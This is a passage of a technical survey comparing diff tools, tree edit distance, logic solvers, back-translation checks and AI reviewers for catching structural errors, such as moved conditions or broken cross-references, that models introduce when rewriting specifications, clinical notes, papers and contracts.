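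Both faulty versions permit exactly one thing the source forbids, which is restarting a service without approval. Each reviewer would see only one version of any document, and different reviewers would see different versions. Most of the documents should be faithful, as in ordinary work, so that the researchers could also measure false alarms. To get credit for finding an error, a reviewer should have to mark its location and explain what is wrong. Fregnan and colleagues applied this standard, which prevents lucky guesses from counting.

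The same experiment could test the four explanations by varying one condition at a time. Some reviewers would have the source and others wouldn't, and some would have a time limit. Some would learn beforehand that the model often makes mistakes. The researchers could also prepare two versions of each document with the same meaning, one clumsy and one fluent.

Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of the wrong wordings and 35% of the structural errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 170 judgements of each kind of error. If each reviewer saw four documents with each kind of error, the experiment would need at least 43 reviewers. Testing the explanations as well would take several times as many.

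## Tests of automated comparison: text diffs, tree diffs and meaning checks

Software that compares the result with the source could show reviewers where to look for the many errors they miss. Text diffs compare words, tree diffs compare structure, and meaning checks compare what the two versions assert or permit. For the server agent's permissions, a text diff marks the words that moved, but only a logic solver returns the case that went wrong, and the solver needs the rules written as formulas instead of prose. A 2026 system called NGAC-IR checks extracted rules by translating them back into English. It flagged about a tenth of the sentences it processed and found 26 of 31 errors, but only one of the four in which a condition had disappeared.

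### Text diffs

A diff program looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words or lines that occurs in the same order in both versions, with gaps allowed. It marks everything else as deleted from the old version or inserted into the new one. If the old version has N words, the new one has M, and they share a subsequence of L, the number of edits is

D = (N − L) + (M − L) = N + M − 2L,

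so the longest common subsequence gives the shortest list of edits. Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, gave a fast way to find it. Most code-review tools, including GitHub's, still apply his method to whole lines, according to Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024), in *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool*.

Imagine a grid with the old lines along the top and the new lines down the side. A path starts in the top left corner. A step to the right deletes an old line, a step down inserts a new one, and a diagonal step keeps a line that is the same in both. Diagonal steps are free, and the program wants the path to the opposite corner with the fewest other steps:

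1. From the starting corner, follow free steps as far as they go.
2. Extend the paths found so far by one deletion or one insertion, then follow free steps again.
3. On each diagonal of the grid, keep only the path that got furthest. Repeat from step 2 until a path reaches the opposite corner.

Suppose a checklist reads "Back up the database", "Stop the server", "Install the update", and a model puts the installation first. The search takes two edits:

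| Edits so far | Path | Old lines used | New lines used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No free steps, because the first lines differ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Delete "Back up the database" | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Insert "Install the update", then keep the next two lines | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Continue the path above and delete "Install the update" | 3 | 3 |

The diff therefore shows "Install the update" as an insertion at the top and a deletion at the bottom. It can't show a move, because Myers's method has only those two kinds of edit, and the lines it keeps must be in the same order in both versions. "Install the update" is last in the old version and first in the new one, so the method can keep either that line or the other two.

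Here is a word-by-word diff of the agent's permissions, ignoring capitals and punctuation, with deletions struck through and insertions in bold:

> ~~With an engineer's approval~~ the agent may restart a service ~~or~~ change its configuration **with an engineer's approval** ~~it may~~ read logs at any time

The diff shows seven deleted words and four inserted ones. The phrase about approval appears twice, so a reviewer can see that it has moved. But "restart a service" is not marked, although restarting is the only action whose rule has changed. To find the error, the reviewer still has to work out what the approval phrase applied to before and what it applies to now.

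A diff can also mark the wrong words. In the nurses' rule from the first section, the condition "if a doctor has signed" moved from the antibiotics to the painkillers. The shortest diff is:

> Nurses may give painkillers ~~and may give antibiotics~~ if a doctor has signed **and may give antibiotics**

The condition has five words and the phrase about antibiotics has four, so it takes fewer edits to keep the condition in place and move the phrase. The condition now applies to a different drug, but its words look unchanged in the diff.

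Line diffs also work poorly when text has been laid out differently. The permissions fill one line in the source and four in the list, with no line in common, so a line diff marks everything. Plain-text files often have a line break every 70 or 80 characters. One extra word near the start of a paragraph can shift every break after it, and the diff then marks the whole paragraph. If a model rewraps all 300 lines of a file and also moves one exception, the reviewer has to find that exception among about 300 deletions and 300 insertions. Unnecessary rewording, which the study of excessive edits found to be common in code repairs, makes the exception even harder to find.

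Many comparison tools can ignore spaces and line breaks so that they don't mark rewrapped text as changed. This can also hide a real error. If a model moves a list item out one level, so that it no longer falls under the condition above it, only the indentation may change.

Text diffs need only the two texts. When a condition, exception, step or small word moves, they nearly always mark something nearby. They are worse at exposing broken cross-references. If rules 1 and 2 swap places, the diff marks the swap but not the later sentence that lets a manager waive "rule 2", which now refers to a different rule. The main drawback is false alarms, because text diffs mark every harmless rewording the same way they mark an error. They are also useless for translation or formalisation, where the two versions share few words.

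### Tree diffs

A tree diff compares how the parts of a document fit together. In a tree of the permissions, each condition can sit above the actions it governs:

```
Source                    List

may                       may
├─ approval               ├─ restart
│  ├─ restart             ├─ approval
│  └─ change              │  └─ change
└─ read                   └─ read
```

The usual measure of difference between two trees is the tree edit distance, and Kaizhong Zhang and Dennis Shasha published an efficient way to compute it in 1989. Paaßen (2018), in *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing*, defines it as the smallest number of edits that turn one tree into the other. An edit can replace a node, which changes its label; delete a node, which passes its children up to its parent; or insert a node between a parent and some of its adjacent children.

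Turning the source tree into the list's tree takes two edits, so the distance between them is 2. Deleting "approval" leaves all three actions directly under "may", and inserting a new "approval" above "change" completes the list. One edit isn't enough, because a replacement would keep the source tree's shape, and a single deletion or insertion would change the number of nodes, which is five in both trees.

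A program finds the edit distance between two trees by breaking the problem into smaller ones. As *RTED* (2012) describes, the program takes a node from the top of each tree and considers deleting one, inserting the other, or matching the two. It solves what remains in the same way and keeps the option that gives the smallest distance. Edits can also have different weights. A user could give a high weight to deleting or inserting a condition and zero weight to replacing one kind of bullet with another, so that changes to conditions stand out. The original algorithm is slow for large trees because its running time can grow with the product of the squares of the two trees' sizes.

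GumTree, one of the best-known tree-diff tools for code, uses a faster approximation and can report moves. It pairs identical branches, starting with the largest, and then pairs the nodes above them if enough of their contents match. In the permissions example, this kind of matching could pair the two approval nodes because both contain "change". It would then report only that "restart" moved out from under "approval", which nearly describes the error.

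But GumTree can pair a node with only one other node. If a faithful list repeated the approval for each action, the tool would have to report one of the two approvals as new. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis show the same problem in a real code change, in which a programmer replaced duplicated code with one shared function. GumTree matched one of the duplicates correctly but matched the other to unrelated new code.

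Alikhanifard and Tsantalis also report an analysis by Fan and colleagues, who found that GumTree made inaccurate matches in 20% to 29% of revised files and that two rival tools did about as badly. Developers of these tools have usually judged them by the length of their edit lists, assuming that shorter lists are easier to understand. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis show real cases where a short list misleads the reader, as the diff of the nurses' rule does. They therefore built a benchmark of 988 code changes with known correct matches. Most existing tools did reasonably well on bug fixes, which tend to be small, but worse on code that programmers had reorganised. The researchers' own tool, which uses knowledge of the programming language, was considerably more accurate, especially on reorganised code.

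A machine-rewritten specification is probably more like reorganised code than like a bug fix. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite experiments in which tree diffs helped professional developers understand complex changes, but their own benchmark tests only whether the matches are correct, not whether seeing them helps reviewers find more errors.

### Why prose needs a parser

The grammar of a programming language gives each valid program a tree, but in prose even the outline can be hard to recover. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *tmu* that LaTeX, a standard format for scientific papers, has no explicit document tree, so tools have to reconstruct the sections and labels. An outline wouldn't be enough to find the error in the permissions, because that error depends on what a phrase inside a sentence applies to. A program has to parse the sentences and choose among their possible structures.

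A parsing mistake can make a tree diff miss a real error or report a false one. If the parser misreads the source as requiring approval only for configuration changes, the source's tree matches the faulty output's tree and the diff misses the error. If the parser misreads a faithful list in the output that way, the diff reports an error that isn't there.

Suppose a condition could attach to either of two actions, and a parser chooses correctly 90% of the time, independently in each version. In 18% of comparisons (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), it misreads exactly one version, which makes a faithful version look faulty or a faulty one look faithful. The comparison therefore flags 18% of the conditions that haven't moved and detects 82% of those that have. If one condition in 100 has really moved, only about 4% of the flagged changes are real. Accuracy of 90% may be optimistic for legal text, given that a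 model got the full structure right in only 40% of the provisions sampled for NormBench.

If the documents are parsed accurately, a tree diff can reveal misplaced conditions or exceptions, changed groupings, and reordered steps. Cross-references aren't part of the tree, so a tree diff has the same trouble with them as a text diff does.

### Comparing graphs of meaning

Some parsers skip grammar and produce a graph of who did what to whom. The most common format is Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), and the usual score for comparing two AMR graphs, Smatch, counts the links they share. This makes it a kind of fragment check. The correct graph for "The teacher asked the student to leave" has four links:

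- ask → teacher (who asked);
- ask → student (whom the teacher asked);
- ask → leave (what the teacher asked for);
- leave → student (who would leave).

The faulty graph described in the first section connects "leave" to the teacher, so three of the four links still match. In a graph with 30 links, 29 would still match after the same mistake.

Another score, SemBLEU, also counts longer paths. The correct graph has one path with two links, from "ask" through "leave" to "student", which the faulty graph lacks. The two graphs share 75% of their single links but no two-link paths. Yuen and colleagues used a language model to repair a leading parser's graphs for a set of difficult sentences. The repairs raised the average SemBLEU score by 5.2% but the Smatch score by only 2.7%.

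Their system found something to repair in about 31% of the difficult sentences and 6% of those from newspapers and websites. If the parses of a sentence and its harmless rewording contain different mistakes, comparing them will raise a false alarm. AMR is also a poor fit for specifications. It normally covers one sentence at a time, so it can't connect a rule to an exception in the next sentence, and it doesn't record the order of quantifiers. It is better at exposing errors such as a change in who leaves.

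### Asking a solver whether two rules agree

A logic solver can test directly whether two rules mean the same thing. It searches for a case in which one rule's formula is true and the other's is false. If it finds one, it returns that case as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the formulas are equivalent. Given the two formulas for the agent's permissions from the first section, the solver returns the case in which the agent restarts a service without approval, which a reviewer can understand without knowing any logic. The solver also doesn't have to try every combination of conditions, which matters for long rules.

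Harmless restructuring doesn't trigger an alarm either. The table compares three versions of the list with the source.

| Version of the list | Words deleted or inserted | Tree edit distance | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval stated once, in an item with both actions (faithful) | 8 | 0 | Equivalent |
| Approval only for configuration changes (faulty) | 11 | 2 | Differs: restart without approval |
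| Approval repeated for each action (faithful) | 15 | 3 | Equivalent |

The faulty list is closer to the source, by both measures of distance, than one of the faithful lists. A reviewer who investigated only the largest differences would check that faithful list instead of the faulty one.

Getting the right formulas is harder than comparing them. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested a way to check a model's formulas when nobody has written the correct ones. They used 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from Texas wildlife law. A model turned each rule into a formula, turned the formula back into English, and turned that English into a new formula, with no memory of the earlier steps. A solver then compared the two formulas, always in under a second. The researchers also had to prepare a vocabulary of close to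 200 logical terms for each area of law.

Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the area of law. After a model diagnosed which step had failed and repaired it, between 79% and 95% passed. To check these results, one of the researchers judged 25 of the formulas without knowing the solver's results. Thirteen of the 14 formulas that had passed captured the rule, as did eight of the 11 that had failed. The other four each got a detail wrong. Most of the failures in this small sample were therefore false alarms, presumably because the mistake came in the back-translation or the second formula.

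None of the repair methods could fix 26 of the rules. Several of the recurring problems were structural: the two formulas grouped "and" and "or" differently, an exception came back with the opposite meaning, or a numerical limit lost the condition it depended on. The method also can't follow a cross-reference to another rule, because it handles each rule separately. With accurate formulas that cover all the relevant rules, a solver can in principle expose any of the six classes of structural error, though detecting errors in the order of steps requires formulas that include time.

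A round-trip test can also miss a mistake. If the first formula omits a condition, the English version will probably omit it too, and so will the second formula, so the two formulas will agree even though both are wrong. A perfect pass rate is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), all 64 requirements in a dialysis benchmark passed a test of this kind, which shows that the formulas were stable under translation but not that they included every condition.

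### Translating back into English

A checker can catch this kind of omission by comparing the back-translation with the source. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to formal specifications of programs and mathematical theorems. One model described each specification in plain English without seeing the original requirement, and another checked whether the description matched the requirement. One requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but in the back-translation, the result contained "all elements except the last one", which made the mistake obvious.

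The researchers tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. About a third of the specifications were harmless rewrites, so a checker couldn't do well by only noticing that someone had edited the text. The score averaged the detection rate and the share of faithful specifications that the checker accepted. Back-translation scored between 88% and 93%, depending on the language. The same judge scored between 80% and 84% when it compared the requirement with the specification directly, and between 83% and 89% when it also had a list of harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch.

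Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, but the method still rejected between 8% and 22% of the faithful specifications. In Lean, it also found fewer errors than the direct comparison with the list (88% compared with 96%). With the strongest judge, a variant of the method scored within a point of that comparison. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which back-translation did worse than direct comparison. The planted errors in the mathematical statements were mostly simple negations. Others changed a number or an inequality, or replaced "for all" with "there exists", but none moved a condition.

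The main objection to back-translation is that the second translation can repair the first. Its errors may cancel out the earlier ones, or the model may write what the author probably meant. For example, a model that turns the agent's faulty list back into a paragraph might restore the approval for restarts because the stricter rule seems more sensible. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on translated farm machinery manuals, reviews the evidence from translation between languages. In early work, a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back perfect. Later research found that the system translating back can recover the original content, which makes a wrong translation look correct. DELEGATE-52's round trips have a similar weakness, since a bad edit can be easy to reverse.

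Hiding the source from the model that translates back reduces this risk. When Amster and colleagues let that model see the requirement, the detection rate fell by six to nine points. But even without the source, a model can still guess what a sensible rule would say.

Back-translation can also reproduce an ambiguous sentence word for word from the wrong formula. The shop in the earlier example refunds goods that are "faulty or unopened if the customer has a receipt". If the shop wants a receipt for every refund, but a model writes a formula that requires one only for unopened goods, a second model could still accurately describe that formula with the same sentence. The comparison would then find no difference. The back-translation needs to be more explicit than the source, for instance by giving each action its own sentence with all its conditions.

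The evidence that back-translation helps people is mixed. *INVAR-Agri* describes a study in which back-translation made 52 users more confident in their translations but didn't make the translations better. In a study with physicians, it exposed a critical error in instructions for a high-risk medicine more often than an automatic estimate of translation quality did.

### NGAC-IR: checking access rules

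Habib and colleagues applied back-translation to access-control rules, which define who may do what with which data. Organisations usually write these rules in prose, but software needs them in a formal notation. Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a US standard, stores them as a graph that links groups of users to resources.

The group's earlier system, *Text2NGAC* (2026), used several commercial language models to build these graphs. Five tests checked the graphs' form, for example whether every link joined the right kinds of node and whether any rule both allowed and denied the same access. To evaluate the tests, the researchers planted 120 errors that granted too much access. One rule, for instance, covered a patient's whole record when the source sentence mentioned only an identification number. The tests caught 11 of the errors (9.2%), since a rule can grant too much access and still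 be well formed.

NGAC-IR, which Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) present in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, adds a check of meaning:

1. A language model fills in a fixed form for each sentence, with the person or group, the action, the resource and any condition.
2. A program without a language model turns the forms into the graph and keeps a link from each rule to its sentence.
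3. A fixed template turns each rule back into an English sentence, and a separate call to a language model judges whether the source sentence states that rule.
4. Five simple checks look for signs of a misreading, such as a sentence that contains "may" or "must" but produced no permission or duty.
5. A person reviews whatever the checks flag.

Because step 3 uses a template instead of a model, the back-translation can't improve the rule without anyone noticing. The judge still could, since it is also a language model.

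The judge found 109 of the 120 planted errors that the tests of form had missed. Across six kinds of planted error, it found 94.6% of 650. It also flagged 2.3% of the permissions and 25.9% of the obligations (things the system must do when some event occurs) that were treated as correct, though many of the flagged obligations seemed to contain real mistakes. None of the planted errors was structural in the sense of moving a condition from one rule to another. In most kinds, the wrong name shared no words with the right one and didn't occur in the sentence, so a fragment check could in principle have found it.

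The test on NGAC-IR's own mistakes is more informative. The system processed 714 sentences from public requirements documents, including those of a health-record system and a university's course-registration system. The researchers marked 31 of the results as errors. The checks sent 75 sentences (10.5%) to a person, with these results:

| Researchers' mark | Sentences | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 31 | 26 |
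| Minor problem | 133 | 24 |
| Correct | 550 | 25 |

Only 4.5% of the correct results were flagged, and about a third of the flagged sentences contained an error. A reviewer who read just the flagged sentences, a tenth of the total, would find most of the errors.

Much of that success came from catching one kind of error. In 18 of the 31 errors, the model had recorded a permission or duty only as a fact about what belongs to what. The checks caught 17 of these and nine of the other 13. Two of the simple checks look specifically for the first kind, and the researchers who wrote them also wrote the guide for marking the results.

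The checks missed three of the four errors that involved a missing condition, partly because the judge only has to decide whether the sentence states the extracted rule. If the model extracts "Students can register" from "Students can register until the term starts", the judge can easily say that it does. No step checks whether every condition in the sentence appears in the rule. Four cases are too few for a reliable detection rate, but the agent's faulty list contains the same kind of mistake, since it permits restarts but omits their condition.

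*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that round trips aren't always reliable. Its check tests whether the formal version covers every clause of the source and whether the source covers every clause of the formal version. This should catch a missing condition, but it will catch a moved one only if each clause includes the action along with its condition, because "with an engineer's approval" occurs in both versions of the permissions.

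### Finding passages that an edit affects

All of these methods compare an old version with a new one, so they are poorly suited to finding a passage that should have changed but didn't. LEDGER, a system described by Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026) in *LEDGER*, deals with this by recording how the parts of a document depend on one another before anyone edits it. Each section, paragraph, figure or table becomes a node in a graph, with four kinds of link:

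- **Contains:** a section and its paragraphs.
- **References:** a passage that names another, as in "see Figure 2".
- **Depends:** a passage that makes sense only with another, such as one that uses a term defined elsewhere. A language model decides whether removing the other passage would leave this one incomplete or ambiguous.
- **Related:** passages on similar topics.

When someone asks for an edit, LEDGER finds the target passage and follows its links to the passages it relies on and those that rely on it. It ranks these passages, with explicit references first and merely related passages last, and gives the model as many as fit within about 1,500 tokens. After the edit, it checks that every reference still has a target and looks for changed terms that other passages use.

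The researchers tested LEDGER with six language models on 1,900 editing tasks, using rule-based programs to measure the consistency of cross-references, terminology and section numbering. The average score was 56.6% when the models were given the whole document and 76.5% with LEDGER, but only 62.5% when LEDGER's dependency links were removed. The comparison may overstate LEDGER's advantage, because the models given the whole document changed only the targeted section, which limited their ability to correct other passages.

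LEDGER did much worse when the task was to move or renumber sections, the edits most likely to break a cross-reference. Its consistency on these tasks was 54%. Its reference check can also miss a reference that now points to the wrong rule. For example, if the rules about encrypting and testing backups swap places, "The manager may waive rule 2" still points to an existing rule, so the check passes even though the manager can now waive encrypting backups instead of testing them. Comparing the text of rule 2 before and after the edit would expose the change.

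The graph may be more useful to a reviewer than the check. It could list the passages that refer to a moved rule, including the manager's sentence, which a diff would leave unmarked. The list will be wrong or incomplete wherever the links are, and a language model has to find many of them. Some of the listed passages will need no change, and the researchers don't report how many.

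## Tests of AI reviewers

A language model can also review a document as a person would, by reading it and reporting errors. In tests with planted errors, AI reviewers usually notice added or altered content but often overlook removals. Only a few tests included structural errors, such as references to the wrong figure. In research papers, AI reviewers found roughly half of these errors or fewer. In a test on contracts, some models found most of the structural errors but also flagged most of the contracts that had no planted error.

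### Missing lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that a text diff can do perfectly. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. Each model saw both versions and had to list exactly the missing lines. For the poems, the prompt presented the shorter version as a recitation from memory.

The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2% across the three kinds of text. On code, no model scored above 40%. The researchers then gave three of the models the reverse task of finding lines from the Harry Potter books inserted into the poems and code. On poems, all three scored about 99.5% for insertions, compared with between 30% and 74% for deletions. On code, they scored at least 86% for insertions and between 29% and 36% for deletions. The choice of insertions probably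 explains part of this gap, because a line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem even to a reader who has never seen the original.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism most language models use to draw on earlier text. Roughly, the model compares what it is looking for with a "key" for each piece of the text and uses the pieces whose keys match best. A deleted line has no key, so the model has nothing to match when it looks for the gap.

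To test this idea, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted a line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and the other two models improved by 17 and 22 points. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because a marker would help any reader by showing where to look and how many lines to find.

Models did worse on poems and number sequences when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for finding one lost exception in a long specification. Reasoning at length before answering improved scores by only 7.9% and used an average of 8,000 extra tokens, more than both versions of a typical document combined. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score much higher. But research from 2026 found a similar gap in a harder task, where the reviewer has no earlier version of the text for comparison.

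AbsenceBench doesn't test moved text. A moved condition leaves a gap in one place and adds words in another, so a model might notice the addition even if it misses the gap. But a reviewer who checks only whether the added words appear in the source will accept them.

### Clinical notes with one fact missing

Fox and colleagues studied LLM judges that review clinical notes drafted by AI from recorded consultations. An LLM judge is a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs, the copy left out a fact from the transcript, and in the other 202, it had something added or altered.

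The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, varying whether it checked only accuracy or also completeness, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. They measured the share of pairs in which each judge rated the flawed note below its clean counterpart, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. A judge from another company's model family showed the same gap.

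In practice, a judge sees one note and has no clean version to compare it with. The two versions of the judge that flagged the most omissions, at 40% and 42%, also flagged 32% of the clean notes. Better instructions helped a little. Telling one judge to report omissions raised its detection rate from 13% to 26% without adding false alarms, but it was already flagging 12% of clean notes. The researchers also used software to search for better prompts, but the apparent gains disappeared on notes that the search hadn't used. Physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so the gap between the two may be peculiar to models.

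### A separate question for each fact

"Is anything important missing?" gives a model nothing in particular to look for. Fox and colleagues therefore replaced it with many narrow questions:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. There were about 39 per note.
2. A model then decides, for each fact, whether the note contains it.

The table compares this method with a judge that gives the whole note one score. All the results come from the same 131 pairs with an omission.

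| Method | Score on omissions |
|---|---|
| One score for the note | 0.570 |
| One score, with the list of facts in the prompt | 0.634 |
| One score, with extended reasoning | 0.670 |
| One score, with the list and extended reasoning | 0.699 |
| A separate answer for each fact | 0.786 |

The list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786. The rest came from making the model answer each question separately. Extended reasoning also helped, but even combined with the list, it didn't close the gap.

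The researchers built the benchmark by listing facts from the transcripts, which could favour a reviewer that works the same way. However, a cruder fact-by-fact checker with its own prompts and its own list scored 0.801 on the same pairs. A physician also examined ten notes on which the fact-by-fact method and the best single-score judge disagreed, without knowing which method had given which verdict, and agreed with the fact-by-fact method every time. The physician was a co-author of the study, and the sample was very small.

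Averaging the answers to reach a decision about the note wastes most of the information, because one missing fact among nearly 40 barely changes the average. Clean notes contained 95.3% of their facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact worked better. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. A cheaper method, a single long prompt telling the model to list the facts and check each one, caught 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

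False alarms were much more common on real notes from commercial products. The two methods flagged 22.4% and 44.2% of the notes in which an earlier review had verified no problem. Some of these flags may have been correct, because the earlier review could have missed errors.

Checking a note against a list of facts from the source also shows only whether the note includes those facts. A note that invents a symptom can still include every fact from the transcript. On added or altered content, the fact-by-fact method scored 0.661, below all eight ordinary judges. Fox and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses it also needs a judge that checks the note's statements against the transcript.

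### Facts that survive in another place

Doctors often record a finding twice, once under the examination and again in the reasoning behind the diagnosis. In 57 of the pairs, the researchers deleted the main statement of a fact but left a restatement elsewhere in the note. The rule about critical facts flagged none of these notes. The long prompt flagged four (7%), about the same as its false-alarm rate on clean notes.

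The methods miss these deletions because they check whether the note contains the fact, and it still does. In about 90% of such cases, the surviving statement was under a different heading from the deleted one. An examination section can read normally even though the conclusions cite a finding that the section no longer records. Arguably, such a note isn't deficient, but Fox and colleagues reply that a reader would have to search the whole note to find the missing information.

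Fox and colleagues compare this problem to "structural consistency". It resembles a misplaced exception, since the content is in the document but not where it belongs. In a specification, a statement's force may also depend on where it appears. Suppose an overview says that restarts need approval, but the rule about restarts has lost that condition. A checker that searches the whole document will find the requirement, while software that enforces only the rule will let an agent restart without approval. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would treat the fact as misplaced, but they haven't tested this.

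### A separate question for each relation

Separate questions might also expose structural errors if they asked about relations instead of facts. In the server agent's permissions, a search for "restart a service" and "an engineer's approval" succeeds in both the source and the faulty list. A list of relations from the source would say:

- Restarting a service requires approval.
- Changing its configuration requires approval.
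- Reading logs doesn't require approval.

A model could then check each statement against the new version, and the first one would fail. This is an inference from the results on clinical notes, because Fox and colleagues tested facts, not relations. Their explanation seems to apply to relations too, since "Has the meaning changed?" is as open a question as "Is anything missing?", whereas "Can the agent restart a service without approval?" gives the model one thing to look up.

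Making the list could be the hardest part. The model has to work out what each condition governs, and the best link score among the leading models on NormBench was only about 0.25. If the list requires approval only for configuration changes, the faulty version will pass. A person could correct the list once and reuse it after each edit to the specification, which may be worthwhile if edits are frequent.

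False alarms would also accumulate. Suppose the model answers 50 questions, as in the earlier example of ten actions and five conditions, and has an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting a problem on each. The chance of at least one false alarm on a faithful version is then 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Fox and colleagues met a similar trade-off when they extended their rule from critical facts to moderately important ones. Detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 35.7%. Many of those alarms occurred because a good note can leave out minor facts. A faithful transformation should keep every relation, so this cause of false alarms would matter less.

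The list should include actions that a condition doesn't govern, like reading logs in the example. Otherwise the check would miss a version that required approval for everything.

### Errors planted in research papers

Three studies planted errors in research papers and asked AI systems to review them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, used psychology papers. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used papers about AI to test a checker they had built with GPT-5. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, compared twelve systems on papers in astrophysics and machine learning.

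| | Litvak | Bianchi and colleagues | Zubeldia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Planted errors | 100 | 90 | 357 |
| Detection rate | 71% for the best system | 60% | 71% and 81% for the best system in each field |
| Share of flags that were false | Not measured | 17%, on other papers | Below 10% for most systems |

In all three studies, the reviewers saw the faulty paper without the original, which is harder than reviewing a transformed document next to its source. A reviewer without the source can notice a moved condition only if it conflicts with something else in the paper or with what the reviewer already knows.

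#### What no system found

The weakest system in Litvak's test caught 30 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. One paper, for example, had lost its statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported everything they measured. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing statements. But nothing in the altered paper shows that they were removed, so a reviewer would have to know what papers of this kind normally include.

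Different models tended to find different errors, while running the same model three times found no more errors than running it once. Combining models therefore raises the detection rate, but gives a person far more to read. The eleven systems that Litvak ranks made over 3,600 comments on the ten papers, presumably with many duplicates. Litvak didn't check how many comments were correct, and some probably described real faults in the original papers.

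#### Cross-references

Bianchi and colleagues' checker missed nearly half of the incorrect references to equations, tables and figures. It found 53.8% of them, its lowest rate for any category. Its highest rate was 66.7%, for errors in mathematics. The test included only 90 errors across four categories, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers measured false alarms on 60 published papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake. People confirmed 263 of its 316 flags. One false alarm was itself an attachment error. An algorithm in the paper used indentation to show that an "else" belonged to the first of two conditions, but the checker attached it to the second. It therefore treated the final step as applying when the first condition held and the second didn't, rather than when the first failed. Bianchi and colleagues attribute the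 mistake to the software that converted the page into text. A specification that relies on indentation could cause the same confusion.

The checker also proposed corrections for 207 confirmed mistakes. Only 157 of the corrections properly fixed the mistake, so reviewers also need to check any AI correction they accept.

#### Graded errors

Zubeldia and colleagues graded the errors in their study as subtle, clear or blatant. Two of the classes graded clear include structural errors or changes of scope, but both also include other errors.

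Errors in the first class change what a paper says about earlier research. One paper originally said that certain searches could provide competitive limits on dark matter "for several leptonic channels" (ways in which dark-matter particles might annihilate). The researchers deleted those words, which widened the claim to every channel, just as losing "except at night" widened the laboratory rule. Other changes include describing an observation as a simulation. Excluding two systems that found almost nothing, reviewers detected an average of 13.1% of the errors in this class in astrophysics and 31.1% in machine learning.

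The second class includes references to the wrong figure, contradictions between methods and results, and mentions of evidence that appears nowhere in the paper. The wrong reference points to a figure that exists, just as "rule 2" in the earlier example pointed to an existing but different rule. Reviewers caught 41.0% of this class in astrophysics and 45.2% in machine learning, compared with 53.5% and 71.1% of the "subtle" general errors, which include typos and inconsistent notation. An AI reviewer that catches every typo may therefore give a false impression of how well it has checked the references.

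Access to a source made little difference unless the system had to use it. Claude Code could download the papers that a manuscript cited, but it never did so in astrophysics, where it found 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, always retrieves cited papers and found 46.7%. Retrieval may not explain the whole difference, because Skepthical also combines models from three companies. It had no such advantage in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better. Still, these results give a reason to make an AI reviewer compare a transformed document with its source passage by passage, rather than only giving it the source.

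Telling the reviewer what to look for raised the detection rate as well. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in astrophysics when given a one-sentence request for a referee's report, and 68.9% when given a page of instructions that named four kinds of error. The share of its flags that were false also rose, from 8.7% to 17.1%. This share counts false flags among all flags, whereas a false-alarm rate usually counts the clean papers that were flagged. It is also less certain than the detection rate, because the models that judged whether a flag was false agreed with one another much less often than the models that judged whether a reviewer had found a planted error.

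### Contracts and formal specifications

In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into contracts and treated structural flaws as a separate category, defined as changes that disrupt a contract's organization, hierarchy or cross-references. Some break a link between clauses, while others may only make the contract harder to navigate. A language model wrote the changes for more than 7,500 contracts, and checks that included human review of a quarter of the changes confirmed that they created real contradictions.

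In the simplest test, each model received the original and the altered contract and answered yes or no to whether there were any discrepancies. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for 92% of the commercial contracts with a structural flaw that caused an internal contradiction, but only 48.8% of its yes answers were correct.

The published figures allow a rough calculation of the false-alarm rate. They imply that about 497 in every 1,000 contracts had a planted flaw. Gemini flagged 92% of these, or 457. If those were 48.8% of all its flags, it made about 937 flags, of which 480 were on the 503 contracts without a planted flaw. Its false-alarm rate was therefore about 95%. The table gives the same calculation for all four models.

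| Model | Flawed contracts flagged | Other contracts flagged (calculated) |
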